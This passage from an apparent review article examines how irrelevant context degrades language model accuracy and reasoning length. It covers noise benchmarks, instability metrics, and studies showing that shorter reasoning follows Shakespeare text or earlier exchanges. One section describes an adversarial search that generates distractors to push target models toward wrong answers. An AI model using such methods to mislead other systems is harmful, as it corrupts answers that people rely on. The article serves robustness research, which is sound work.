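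GSM-DC gives another reason for doubt. All its sentences come from the same templates and use the same kinds of names, so their wording barely distinguishes the relevant ones, and the model has to trace which quantity depends on which. With fifteen distractors, Grok-3-Beta still produced a flawless five-step solution in 19% of cases. That is a poor score, but a model that only matched surface patterns would hardly ever produce a flawless solution.

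Some of the added clauses may also be relevant. "But five of them were smaller than average" sounds like a correction to the count, and someone who sorts fruit for sale might well leave out the small ones. A reader who knows that school problems seldom include a number for no reason has some grounds to use it. In a problem about snowballs, a reader has no such grounds to use the remark that Jay's sister is 3 years older than Jay. Combining both kinds of error into one score makes it hard to tell poor reasoning from a different reading of the question.

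Irrelevant content distracts people too, but we don't conclude from this that they can't reason. Yang and colleagues compare their results to the Flanker task, a psychology experiment in which people respond more slowly and less accurately when distracting letters surround a target letter. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, but note that critics have questioned whether such experiments are valid.

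These comparisons are loose. The Flanker task measures quick reactions to letters, while someone solving a word problem has unlimited time to reread it. Neither team gave its test items to people, and neither did Lee's team or Su's. Without human scores on the same problems, we cannot tell whether a model is unusually distractible or makes the mistakes that a hurried student would.

### An assumption that everything is relevant

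In conversation, people usually mention things for a reason. A model trained on human writing may therefore treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including contextual diversions such as the remark about video equipment in a request for a meeting room.

The assumption often helps. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that, given only the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B's top answers were "love" and "football". When a statement about Russia's main language came first, the model shifted to words such as "Spanish". The statement doesn't contain the answer, but it shows that the answer should be a language. Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in nearly every model tested.

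With moral distractors, the same process leads to a worse result. When Qwen3-4B reasoned about a scenario that followed a passage about a messy roommate, it wrote that this earlier experience "might influence their decision". It had replaced the question of what to do with the question of what a person in that mood would probably do. This interpretation has some basis, since the passages describe things that happened to "you" and the question then asks what "you" would do. Shaw and colleagues caution that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on the situation.

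If models make these errors because they assume everything in the prompt is relevant, telling them otherwise should help. The same team tried an instruction to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances, with mixed results. For Qwen3-4B, the drop in score with unpleasant passages shrank from 11.9 points to 1.8. It grew slightly for Llama, from 29.7 to 31.1, and for Gemma, from 1.7 to 2.8. Assuming relevance is therefore a good explanation for Qwen's errors but not for Llama's. Neutral passages also lowered Llama's score by 20 points, even though a detail such as untangling a hairdo seems to give no reason to abandon an injured person.

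Random documents and old chats on other subjects raise the same problem. A cooperative reader would set them aside as unrelated, but they lowered the scores of models in NoisyBench by between 6 and 14 points. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested small models, with up to 2.2 billion parameters, on questions whose answers appeared in their training data. Adding irrelevant documents lowered accuracy even though the prompt also contained a document with the answer. For noise like this, a general difficulty in picking out the right text is a simpler explanation than a tendency to treat everything in the prompt as relevant.

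### A habit of acting on requests

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and this training may make them too quick to treat text as instructions. DistractionIF most directly supports this explanation. For example, a model that shortens its story because the document contains a note about mobile screens has treated that note as a command.

Lee and colleagues found a similar effect while deciding where to put the noise. When a random chat history came after the question, models tended to answer the last message in the chat and lost more accuracy than in any other arrangement. Chat models should normally behave this way, since the latest message is usually the one that needs a reply. The team therefore put all noise before the question. Sharded conversations don't have this safeguard against "um" and "ok" messages, because each is the latest message when the model replies to it.

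If the habit comes from instruction training, models without that training should be less easily distracted. Shaw and colleagues tested three models on the moral choices before and after instruction training. Unpleasant passages reduced accuracy more in the trained versions of Llama (29.7 points, against 5.1 in the untrained version) and Qwen (11.9 against 6.7), but less in the trained version of Gemma (1.7 against 10.0). The untrained versions chose the right action only 65 to 72% of the time without a passage, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The passages also contain no requests, so this is at best an indirect test.

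A tendency to follow requests can't explain the kiwi problem, the Seafood Supermarkets or the random documents either, because none of them contains a request. That tendency probably explains only one kind of distraction.

The effect of model size supports this division. When Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on NoisyBench, noise generally hurt the larger ones less, although there was almost no difference between 14 and 32 billion. On DistractionIF, larger Qwen3 models did worse. Larger models may be better both at recognising that a document is irrelevant to the question and at noticing and carrying out a request in the middle of a document.

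The two results are not fully comparable because NoisyBench was designed for models that reason before answering, whereas the clearest decline on DistractionIF appeared without written reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered the DistractionIF scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised those of three mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Two of those three are also larger than any of the others, so Su and colleagues could not separate the effect of the design from that of size. For now, a larger model seems a reasonable choice when the context contains unrelated documents, but a risky one when it is full of notes addressed to other people.

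## Does a stable average mean a robust model?

A model's average score can stay the same while noise changes many of its answers, if the noise corrects as many answers as it spoils. For example, Chen and colleagues found that the average score on database queries did not change after two neutral questions. The questions may have had no effect, or they may have helped as often as they hurt.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that noise often barely changed a model's overall accuracy, yet it sharply lowered accuracy on some questions and raised it on others.

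### Forty answers to every question

Their noise consists of made-up words such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", which a program built from random letters. By default, 10,000 tokens of these words come before each question. The words mean nothing, so they can't change the right answer or hint at it. This test therefore avoids the doubts about diversions that sound like requirements.

The questions come from four benchmarks:

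- 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions
- 190 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- 500 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many academic subjects
- 500 from SimpleQA Verified, which asks for short facts

Eight models answered every question 20 times without noise and 20 times with it, for a total of more than half a million answers. Repeating each question gives a proportion of correct answers instead of a single right or wrong result.

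For question *i*, let *s*<sub>i0</sub> be the share of correct answers without noise and *s*<sub>ic</sub> the share with it. The change is Δ<sub>i</sub> = *s*<sub>ic</sub> − *s*<sub>i0</sub>. Zhang and colleagues summarise the changes over *N* questions in two ways. Instability, or INS, is the average size of the change in either direction:

INS = (1/*N*) Σ |Δ<sub>i</sub>|

Worst-tail degradation, or WTD, is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

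Suppose a test has ten questions. Noise raises accuracy by 0.4 on one, lowers it by 0.4 on another and leaves the other eight unchanged. The average change is 0, so the model looks perfectly robust. INS is (0.4 + 0.4)/10 = 0.08. The worst 10% is a single question, so WTD is 0.4.

### Correcting for chance

Both measures would be above zero even if noise had no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, it might get 8 out of 20 right in one set of runs and 12 in the next. The average gap between two such sets is about 13 percentage points. INS counts gaps in either direction as changes, so they don't cancel out.

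WTD also exaggerates the damage because it selects the questions with the largest measured losses, and some of those are questions where the model was lucky without noise or unlucky with it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 experiments in which the added text had no effect, and worked out how much INS and WTD would arise by chance. They call this level the noise floor, where "noise" means random variation, not the added text. They then subtracted it from the measured values. The correction is large. On GPQA, it lowered GPT-5.5's WTD by 16.8 points, from 28.9 to 12.1.

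As a check, they also split the runs in half, picked the worst questions using one half and measured the loss on those questions in the other. If a question did badly in the first half only by chance, there is no reason to expect the same in the second. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, this method gave a higher WTD than the subtraction for all eight models, so the main figures probably don't overstate the damage.

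### Small averages and large losses

The table shows INS and WTD in percentage points, after subtracting the noise floor.

| Model | INS, MMLU-Pro | WTD, MMLU-Pro | INS, GPQA | WTD, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 | 15.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 5.4 | 21.4 | 6.6 | 22.6 |
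| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.4 | 47.3 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 | 15.3 | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.9 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 21.6 |

GPT-5.5 was among the steadiest models. In a comparison of four levels of reasoning effort, noise never changed its average accuracy by more than half a point, but the model lost 10 to 12 points on the worst tenth of the questions in the table.

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of gains and losses cancelling out. It averaged 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, and noise changed that average by 0.0 points. Its INS before the correction was 6.5 points, so gains and losses must each have averaged about 3.25 points across all questions. The worst-affected tenth of questions lost an average of 30.7 points each, which is equivalent to 3.07 points across all questions. That tenth therefore accounted for almost all of the measured loss.

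Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2 points on its worst GPQA questions, or 61.7 when measured by splitting the runs. A model can't lose more accuracy than it had to begin with, so without noise Mistral must have averaged at least 62% on these questions and wasn't just guessing. But the worst tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected loss is 49 to 79 points.

A model can also have a low WTD because its accuracy was already low without noise. GPT-4.1's WTD was only 5.4 points on HLE, but it answered just 3.8% of those questions correctly without noise, so its accuracy had little room to fall. A model's result on one benchmark also doesn't predict its result on another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest WTD on GPQA, but lost 27.4 points on the worst tenth of SimpleQA.

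Equal gains and losses cancel out for someone who asks many different questions and cares only about how many answers are right. They can still hurt a company that tests a particular task with clean prompts, finds that the model handles it well, and then uses the model in software that adds old messages and search results. If the model gets worse at that task, improvements on questions the company never asks don't make up for it.

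### Why gains and losses come out nearly equal

It seems odd that noise corrects about as many answers as it spoils. Most models in these tests get more than half the questions right, so there are more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Multiple-choice questions also have more wrong options than right ones.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains a similar balance in compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. When a model is right, its top answer usually scores well above the second, so a small disturbance seldom changes it. Wrong answers have a narrower margin and change more often. With four options, a model that switches from a wrong answer has about a one-in-three chance of choosing the right one, usually slightly higher because the remaining options are not equally attractive.

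Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If a disturbance changes 3% of the right answers, the model loses 2.4 correct answers. If it also changes 30% of the 20 wrong answers, and 40% of those six become right, the model gains 2.4, so its average stays the same.

The explanation depends on how narrow the leads are, not on what disturbs them, so it probably applies to added text too. It works less well for SimpleQA, where a model has no options to choose from and would rarely guess the right name or date. Gains there more likely come from facts the model recalls on some runs but not others.

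A stable average may therefore reflect the format of a test more than the model. Noise is also likely to leave the average stable only if it favours no particular answer. A distractor that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a wage that the user proposes and then withdraws, should spoil more answers than it corrects and so lower the average.

### Which questions change?

The affected questions differ from model to model. Zhang and colleagues compared the change on each question between pairs of models and found correlations close to zero.

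Random error could explain the low correlations between models, so the team checked how repeatable the changes were. They randomly split each model's runs into halves and correlated the changes in the two halves. The average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.73. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have measured at least 0.22, so random error doesn't explain the low correlations on MMLU-Pro. The evidence is weaker for some pairs of models on GPQA, because the halves correlated at only 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

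Results from smaller open models also support this. The team read the probability of the right option directly from these models, which removes the random variation between runs. The changes were still almost unrelated across model families. Even between the versions of Gemma before and after its final training, the changes had a correlation of only 0.01.

Testers therefore can't draw up one list of fragile questions and use it for every model. They also can't easily predict whether accuracy on a question will rise or fall. Changes tended to be larger on questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, but the correlation was modest (0.21, when random error would limit even a perfect relationship to about 0.43), and this inconsistency hardly predicted the direction of the change.

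Some of GPT-5.4's answers without reasoning show that it can take little to change whether the model is right. One question asked for 22/2 + 9, and the correct answer, 20, was option H. Without noise, the model first chose "A. 19", then worked out that the sum was 20 and corrected itself. With noise, it made the same first choice but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Noise helped on another question, which asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. The model chose Z, which is not a vowel, without noise and correctly chose E with noise.

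### Other kinds and amounts of noise

Real prompts rarely put thousands of made-up words before a question, so Zhang and colleagues also tested random real tokens, web pages, and 20 turns of other questions and answers from the same benchmark. All of these caused instability on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The earlier questions and answers, which are the closest of the four contexts to a real conversation, produced the highest INS on both benchmarks, perhaps because they most resemble the task.

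No kind of noise was worst in every respect. Made-up words caused the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro and the lowest on SimpleQA. The questions affected by different kinds of noise overlapped only partly, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. A model that passes a test with web pages as noise may therefore fail on different questions when the noise is an old chat.

Even 10 tokens of made-up words, perhaps three or four words, caused measurable INS and WTD. GPT-5.4's WTD kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Kukreja and colleagues found a similar levelling off in five smaller models, where the internal score of the correct answer stopped falling once the irrelevant text reached about 50 tokens.

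A few strange words are about as long as the fillers in a conversation, so an "um" plausibly also changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. But "um" is far more common in training data than "grfogdm", and all the questions in this study stand alone. None of the eight models had to reply to the noise or combine facts from several messages.

### Does better training make models steadier?

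Instability can increase as a model improves. Zhang and colleagues tested the open model OLMo-3-7B on MMLU at successive points in its training, with 1,000 tokens of noise. INS and WTD rose during the first stage as the model learned to answer the questions. Training on example replies then changed its accuracy only slightly but made it much less stable. Later training on pairs of better and worse replies raised both accuracy and instability.

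Two other models had the same pattern. Qwen3.5-9B's WTD rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points after its final training. Gemma-4-12B's rose from 24.5 to 40.7, although its average loss shrank from 0.5 points to 0.1. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that training had made Gemma more robust.

Part of this increase may come from greater confidence. Suppose noise makes two models switch from the right option to a wrong one. If the probability of the right option falls from 60% to 40% in the first model and from 95% to 5% in the second, the first changes by 20 points and the second by 90. Final training often makes models more confident in their choices, which would raise INS and WTD even if the preferred answer switched no more often. At an early stage, OLMo scored 25.4%, about what guessing among four options would give, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

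*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, a strong positive correlation between how well models perform and how consistent they are when the prompt varies. The two findings are compatible. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can't vary much, so high scores and consistency will go together across easy and hard tasks. But one stage of a model's training can still add a little accuracy and a lot of instability.

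### Reasoning helps, up to a point

Much of the instability in the main results comes from models that answer with little reasoning. In the standard prompt, Zhang and colleagues asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation", and several models did no separate reasoning first. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-4.1's replies on MMLU-Pro grew from about 300 to 500 tokens and its results became much steadier.

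| Benchmark | INS, brief answer | INS, step by step | WTD, brief answer | WTD, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| HLE | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The smaller improvement on SimpleQA makes sense, because working through a problem can fix an arithmetic mistake but helps less with recalling who finished second in a football group.

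GPT-5.4 improved most when its reasoning level went from none to low. Going from medium to high did not reduce WTD for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At the high level, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. The large figures in the main table are therefore a poor guide to models that reason at length. However, reasoning does not remove the problem, and noise can shorten the reasoning.

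### What a single run can't show

When a tester runs each question once with noise and once without, chance alone can produce many apparent prediction flips. If a model has the same probability *p* of being right in both cases, one run will be right and the other wrong with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 32% for *p* = 0.8.

Reducing the randomness in a model's answers doesn't solve this. Suppose noise lowers the chance of a right answer to a question from 55% to 45%. At the lowest setting, a model that answers with a single letter always picks its most likely option. This makes the run repeatable, but the model may go from always getting the question right to always getting it wrong, even though the probability of the right answer fell by only 10 points.

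Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty in a score. Prediction variance arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data variance arises because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Repeating the runs reduces only prediction variance. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that prediction variance was usually larger than data variance when both models answered the same questions.

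This is good news for noise tests, because repeated runs are easier to get than new questions. If a tester runs each of *N* questions *K* times with and without noise, the standard error of the average change is approximately

√[(*V* + 2*U*/*K*)/*N*]

where *V* is the variance of the true changes between questions and *U* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). With 500 questions, *V* = 0.01 and *U* = 0.05, the standard error is 1.5 points for single runs and 0.5 for 20 runs. These values are only illustrative, but they show how a drop of 2 points could be unconvincing in one design and clear in the other.

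Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Comparing two models with one run each on these problems can typically detect differences as small as about 8 points. Averaging over many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Singh and colleagues measured drops of 2.5 to 3 points using fewer than 164 conversations.

However, repeating the test does not stop gains and losses from cancelling out in the average. Twenty runs would give a more precise estimate of GPT-4.1's average change, but it would still be zero. A tester has to keep the results for each question and report gains and losses separately.

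### Random noise and the worst possible distractor

WTD picks out the questions most harmed by one kind of noise. Some tests instead search for the most harmful noise for each question, and their results can be many times larger.

In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a search for multiple-choice questions. A language model receives the question, the right answer and a wrong one, and writes an addition meant to lead a target model to the wrong answer. The program checks that the addition's meaning and length are acceptable, measures how often the target model still answers correctly, and develops the most damaging versions further.

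On seven models from 2024, average accuracy fell from 84.3% to 32.3%. When the team had a model write a single distractor for each question without searching, accuracy fell only to 77.4%. The gap between the 52-point and 7-point losses is mostly due to the difference in method.

Choosing the worst of several distractors for each question could explain a gap of that size. With one unsearched distractor, the model still got right about 92% of the questions it had answered correctly without one. If each new attempt had the same effect independently of the others, and the tester kept the worst of eleven, accuracy would be 84.3% × 0.918<sup>11</sup>, or 33%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the search is better than random trial and error. But it shows that a model can keep most of its right answers under any given distractor, and still have some distractor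 for most questions that leads it to a wrong answer.

Searching also magnifies mistakes in the check that candidates keep the question's meaning. If 3% of candidates changed the right answer but passed the check, a random test would contain 3% bad items. With ten candidates per question, 26% of the questions would have at least one bad candidate, and the search would tend to choose it because the model's correct answer would be marked wrong.

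The two methods also give different results on whether models share the same vulnerable questions. Huang and colleagues found that, for any two models, about 82% of questions were either vulnerable in both or resistant in both, compared with about half expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues found almost no overlap between models. A likely reason is that a searched distractor supports a particular wrong option, and some options are likely to mislead every model. Because made-up words don't favor any option, they mainly change answers that were already unstable in that model.

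*Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the search study, says that distractors from fixed templates or retrieved documents have limited effect on newer models. This is a reason to search for distractors when testing for weaknesses. But to measure how often ordinary clutter causes errors, a tester has to draw the noise at random from the kind of text users send.

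A strict scoring rule can have the same effect as a search. Shi and colleagues reported two kinds of accuracy on the word problems in GSM-IC. Micro accuracy is the average over all versions of the problems, each with an added sentence. Macro accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it. Of the problems that the basic prompts solved without noise, they solved every version of no more than 18%.

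That figure depends heavily on the number of versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve 40 out of 40 only 13% of the time. Macro accuracy is useful for comparing models on the same versions, but much less useful for predicting how one irrelevant remark will affect one problem.

Kukreja and colleagues tested how much the choice of distractor matters. Their experiments with short irrelevant sentences used the most damaging sentence for each question. When they instead used a random sentence, one of median harm, or the same sentence for every question, the same parts of the network responded in the same way, but the size of the damage depended on how they chose the sentence.

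## What do the tests show about how models rely on context?

Current models react to much more of their context than a task requires. They can identify a passage as irrelevant and still check their answers less often when it is present. Early dialogue models reacted to too little of their context, and researchers treated a reply that stayed the same when the context changed as a sign of failure.

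### Early models that barely reacted

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, damaged the earlier part of a conversation and measured the effect on the next reply. They tried ten kinds of damage, such as reordering the messages, deleting some of them, and shuffling the words inside every message. They assumed that a model makes little use of information if destroying it has little effect on the model.

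On a set of everyday conversations, a small transformer had a perplexity of 28.73 on the real replies, and shuffling the words in every earlier message raised it by only 0.15. In a conversation about buying a silk coat, another model in the same study replied "How much is it?" whether or not the earlier words were in order.

A model that uses the history should do worse when it is shuffled, because shuffling destroys information. In a noise test, such as adding an "um", no information is lost, so the model should do equally well.

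Deleting all the nouns from the history raised the transformer's perplexity by 2.60, about 17 times as much as shuffling did, so it used some of the words but hardly used their order. History mattered more in a game where two speakers have to find out which friend they share. There, removing everything except the last message raised a transformer's perplexity from 10.63 to 30.74. Everyday conversation may require less history, since a question like "How much is it?" is reasonable in almost any shop.

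*Learning from Perturbations* (2021) took the results as a sign that dialogue models may represent the conversation history poorly, and proposed a training method to improve that representation. Sankar and colleagues tested models that were very small by today's standards, and their transformer had only two layers.

### Switching tasks in one conversation

By 2024, researchers were concerned that models reacted too much to context. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave models six turns of one task, each a user message and a correct reply, and then a question from a different task. The earlier task should not affect the new answer.

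Six news summaries in the conversation history lowered accuracy on abstract algebra questions by 8% for GPT-4, 10% for GPT-3.5, 19% for Llama-2-7B and 23% for Mistral-7B, compared with having no history. Six movie reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, raised Mistral-7B's algebra accuracy by 12% but lowered GPT-4's by 9%. When the final task was to classify a review, eleven of the twelve changes after a task switch were below 3%. Some results are very uncertain. GPT-3.5's 10% loss, for example, has a margin of 11 points either way.

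The team also measured how much the history changed the model's preferred reply. If *r* is the reply to question *u* with no history, and *h* is the history, the sensitivity is the average of

log [*P*(*r* | *u*) / *P*(*r* | *u*, *h*)]

Putting movie reviews before algebra gave Llama a sensitivity of 9.91, so its original reply typically became about 20,000 times less likely. Mistral's sensitivity was 0.83, which made its original reply typically 2.3 times less likely.

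High sensitivity doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Llama's sensitivity was highest, at 31.51, when the history was also algebra, yet its accuracy changed by only about 1%. A model may be far less likely to repeat a reply word for word but still give the same answer in other words.

Gupta and colleagues found little to explain the losses. The loss did not correlate with the length of the earlier replies, and it correlated only weakly with the difference between the two tasks. All four models are now obsolete, but the question of how one task affects the next has come up again with models that write long reasoning traces.

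### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models the same problems in four conditions:

- the problem alone
- two independent problems in one message
- 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, then the problem
- an earlier exchange about a different problem, then the problem

The tests used 400 olympiad mathematics problems and the science questions from GPQA. The table gives accuracy (%) and the average number of reasoning tokens for the problem alone. The other columns give the change from these values, in percentage points for accuracy and in per cent for tokens. The token count is per problem when a message contains two problems.

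| Task and model | Alone | Two problems | After Shakespeare | After an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 / 28,771 | −12.1 / −30% | −6.7 / −43% | −7.5 / −40% |
| Olympiad, Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 / 9,240 | −19.9 / −39% | −5.7 / −32% | −1.7 / −19% |
| Olympiad, gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 / 24,180 | −9.8 / −28% | −9.8 / −51% | −4.5 / −18% |
| Olympiad, Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 / 23,090 | −15.8 / −41% | −2.5 / −14% | −0.3 / −6% |
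| Olympiad, Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 / 29,615 | −9.8 / −34% | −4.0 / −21% | −2.0 / +3% |
| GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 / 12,364 | −1.5 / −41% | −3.0 / −44% | −1.3 / −62% |
| GPQA, Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 / 3,638 | −4.3 / −39% | −1.5 / −44% | −5.6 / −63% |
| GPQA, gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 / 10,762 | −14.3 / −31% | −20.7 / −66% | −5.8 / −58% |
| GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 / 12,927 | −0.2 / −39% | 0.0 / −16% | −0.9 / −74% |
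| GPQA, Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 / 11,121 | −10.9 / −31% | −3.6 / −31% | −8.4 / −58% |

The models wrote shorter reasoning traces in every noisy condition except one, where Kimi's were slightly longer. The largest reduction the paper reports, 74%, was for Gemini on GPQA when the question followed an earlier exchange. Gemini's accuracy there fell by only 0.9 points, so most of the missing reasoning was apparently unnecessary.

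On the olympiad problems, the models that shortened their reasoning most after Shakespeare text also lost the most accuracy. Gemini's traces were 14% shorter and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points, while gpt-oss-120b's traces were 51% shorter and its accuracy fell by 9.8 points. The other three models fall in between, in the same order on both measures. However, five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the relationship is less clear on GPQA. There, all five models shortened their reasoning by 58 to 74% after an earlier exchange, but their accuracy losses ranged from 0.9 to 8.4 points.

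Problem difficulty could explain part of this. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each and found that accuracy after Shakespeare text fell mainly on the medium and hard problems. On an easy problem, a further check usually confirms an answer that is already right.

The condition with two problems is the least like a noise test, because the model has to solve both. Gemma's drop of almost 20 points there may come from dividing its effort between them, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of irrelevant text.

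The subject of the added text made almost no difference. With olympiad lemmas and their proofs instead of Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% rather than 64.0%, and its reasoning was similarly short. Even short additions had an effect. On MATH-500, a set of easier mathematics problems, a few hundred added tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions cut it by about half. An "um" is much shorter than a few hundred tokens, but the model's reply to it might bring the total close to that length.

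The effect seems to come mainly from training models to reason at length. On MATH-500, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces became 53% shorter after Shakespeare text, but its replies with reasoning switched off became only 19% shorter. The contrast was sharper for the open model Olmo-3-7B, where replies from the version without long reasoning grew from 925 to 1,162 tokens, while traces from the first reasoning version shrank from 2,671 to 1,908.

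### The same trace with different context

With Shakespeare in the prompt, Qwen3-32B produced shorter traces on MATH-500, mostly because it wrote less after reaching its first candidate answer. That part of the trace shrank from 2,624 to 1,677 tokens, which was about nine tenths of the total reduction. The model also reached its first candidate answer slightly sooner, after 698 tokens instead of 797.

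The team then tested whether the added text caused the model to stop earlier. They took finished traces from noisy prompts, removed the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. They varied only the amount of Shakespeare before the problem and the partial trace. The model finished its reasoning in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000.

Words that often introduce a check also became rarer. "But" appeared in 46% of the continuations with no added text and 20% with 16,000 tokens, and "wait" fell from 11% to 5%. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The partial trace had already reached 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10. With no added text, the model then considered negative integers. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it gave 27 as its final answer.

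The partial traces were identical, so their content can't explain the difference. The team cut each trace near the place where a noisy run had ended, which may favour ending there again when the noise is present. But Qwen3.5-27B also finished traces from its clean runs more often when text was added. It finished them in 12.2% of cases with no added text, 14.8% after Shakespeare, 18.8% after one earlier exchange and 28.8% after four.

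An earlier exchange raised the share of clean-run traces Gemma finished from 35.0% to 56.8%, but Shakespeare text left it almost unchanged at 35.5%. The effect of earlier exchanges is therefore more consistent than that of Shakespeare text. Many chat formats keep the model's earlier answers in the history but drop the reasoning behind them, so the model may be imitating a short solution. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

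The traces contain no sign that the Shakespeare text confused the models. Across 500 problems, Qwen3-32B's traces mention the plays only a few times, and each mention is quickly dismissed. The trace for one geometry problem contains a reference to the exile of Coriolanus, followed by a remark that it is unrelated and a return to the square and rectangle in the question. Such dismissals are poor evidence that the noise had no effect.

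Added text also made the model more confident. The team asked Qwen3-32B to rate its confidence in partial solutions from its clean runs. For the same solutions, it chose the highest rating 62.0% of the time with no added text and 90.4% of the time with 16,000 tokens of added text. Higher confidence could explain why it checked less, though both changes may have the same cause.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the missing checks lowered accuracy. They took traces the models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end, and let the models continue. Gemma, which had lost 5.7 points on the olympiad problems, recovered 1.3 points with the plays still in the prompt and 4.8 with the plays removed. Qwen3.5-27B, which had lost 6.7 points, recovered only 0.7 with the plays and 1.5 without them.

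Missing checks can therefore account for most of Gemma's loss, but probably a smaller part of Qwen's. However, one late check does not replace a full reasoning trace produced without noise, and Qwen's total reasoning was still about 9,000 tokens shorter than in the noise-free case. For both models, the same request to check helped less when the irrelevant text was left in.

### Does more reasoning protect a model?

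If noise causes errors by cutting reasoning short, more reasoning should help, but the evidence seems to conflict. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy on NoisyBench falls as models use more reasoning tokens. In contrast, *The Illusion of Robustness*, which used made-up words as noise, found that reasoning reduced INS and WTD but did not eliminate either.

Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the distractor was to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the reasoning became longer. This doesn't show that the same model would have done better by reasoning less, because they didn't control the amount of reasoning. Similar distractors may make a question harder, which would lead to both more reasoning and more errors.

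By contrast, the study with made-up words changed the reasoning effort and kept the questions the same, so it is better evidence of what reasoning does. Most of the benefit came at low effort, whereas NoisyBench used the high setting wherever a model offered a choice. Both studies could therefore be right if a little reasoning helps a lot and more adds little or does harm.

The type of noise also differed. A string such as "grfogdm" contains nothing to reason about, whereas a hard negative distractor contains names, numbers and claims that a model may use at any step of its solution. A longer trace has more steps where this can happen.

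Different tasks also produce different errors. When GPT-5.4 answered MMLU-Pro questions without reasoning, 61.6% of the errors introduced by made-up words were calculation mistakes. On SimpleQA, 96% were wrong facts, which writing out the steps is less likely to correct. Many NoisyBench questions require the model to decide which document to rely on. If it picks the wrong one, it can reason carefully and still answer incorrectly.

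A distractor's similarity to the problem and its length may also have opposite effects on how much a model reasons. In NoisyBench, more similar distractors came with longer reasoning, but longer distractors came with slightly shorter outputs, which is consistent with the shorter traces after Shakespeare. The olympiad lemmas complicate this explanation because they were close to the subject of the problems and still shortened the reasoning. The Shakespeare prompt labelled the plays as "old data". If the lemmas had the same label, the models had a good reason to skip them.

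Similar and unrelated text also seem to affect confidence differently. As Lee and colleagues added up to ten hard negatives, the models became less certain. The entropy of their outputs rose, meaning that they spread their probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Adding Shakespeare, by contrast, made Qwen3-32B more confident. The studies used different models and measured confidence differently, but the results suggest that a model may reason too little after unrelated text and spend its extra reasoning on the wrong material after similar text.

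Lee and colleagues found more direct evidence that extra steps can hurt. They gave models a workflow with several planning steps and tools such as a search engine and a calculator. The workflow improved performance on clean tasks, but with all three kinds of noise, models did worse with it than without it. The team believes the workflow led models to rely on noisy text and carry early mistakes into later steps. Because the workflow added tools as well as steps, the result doesn't show that longer reasoning alone is harmful.

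### Copying from the context

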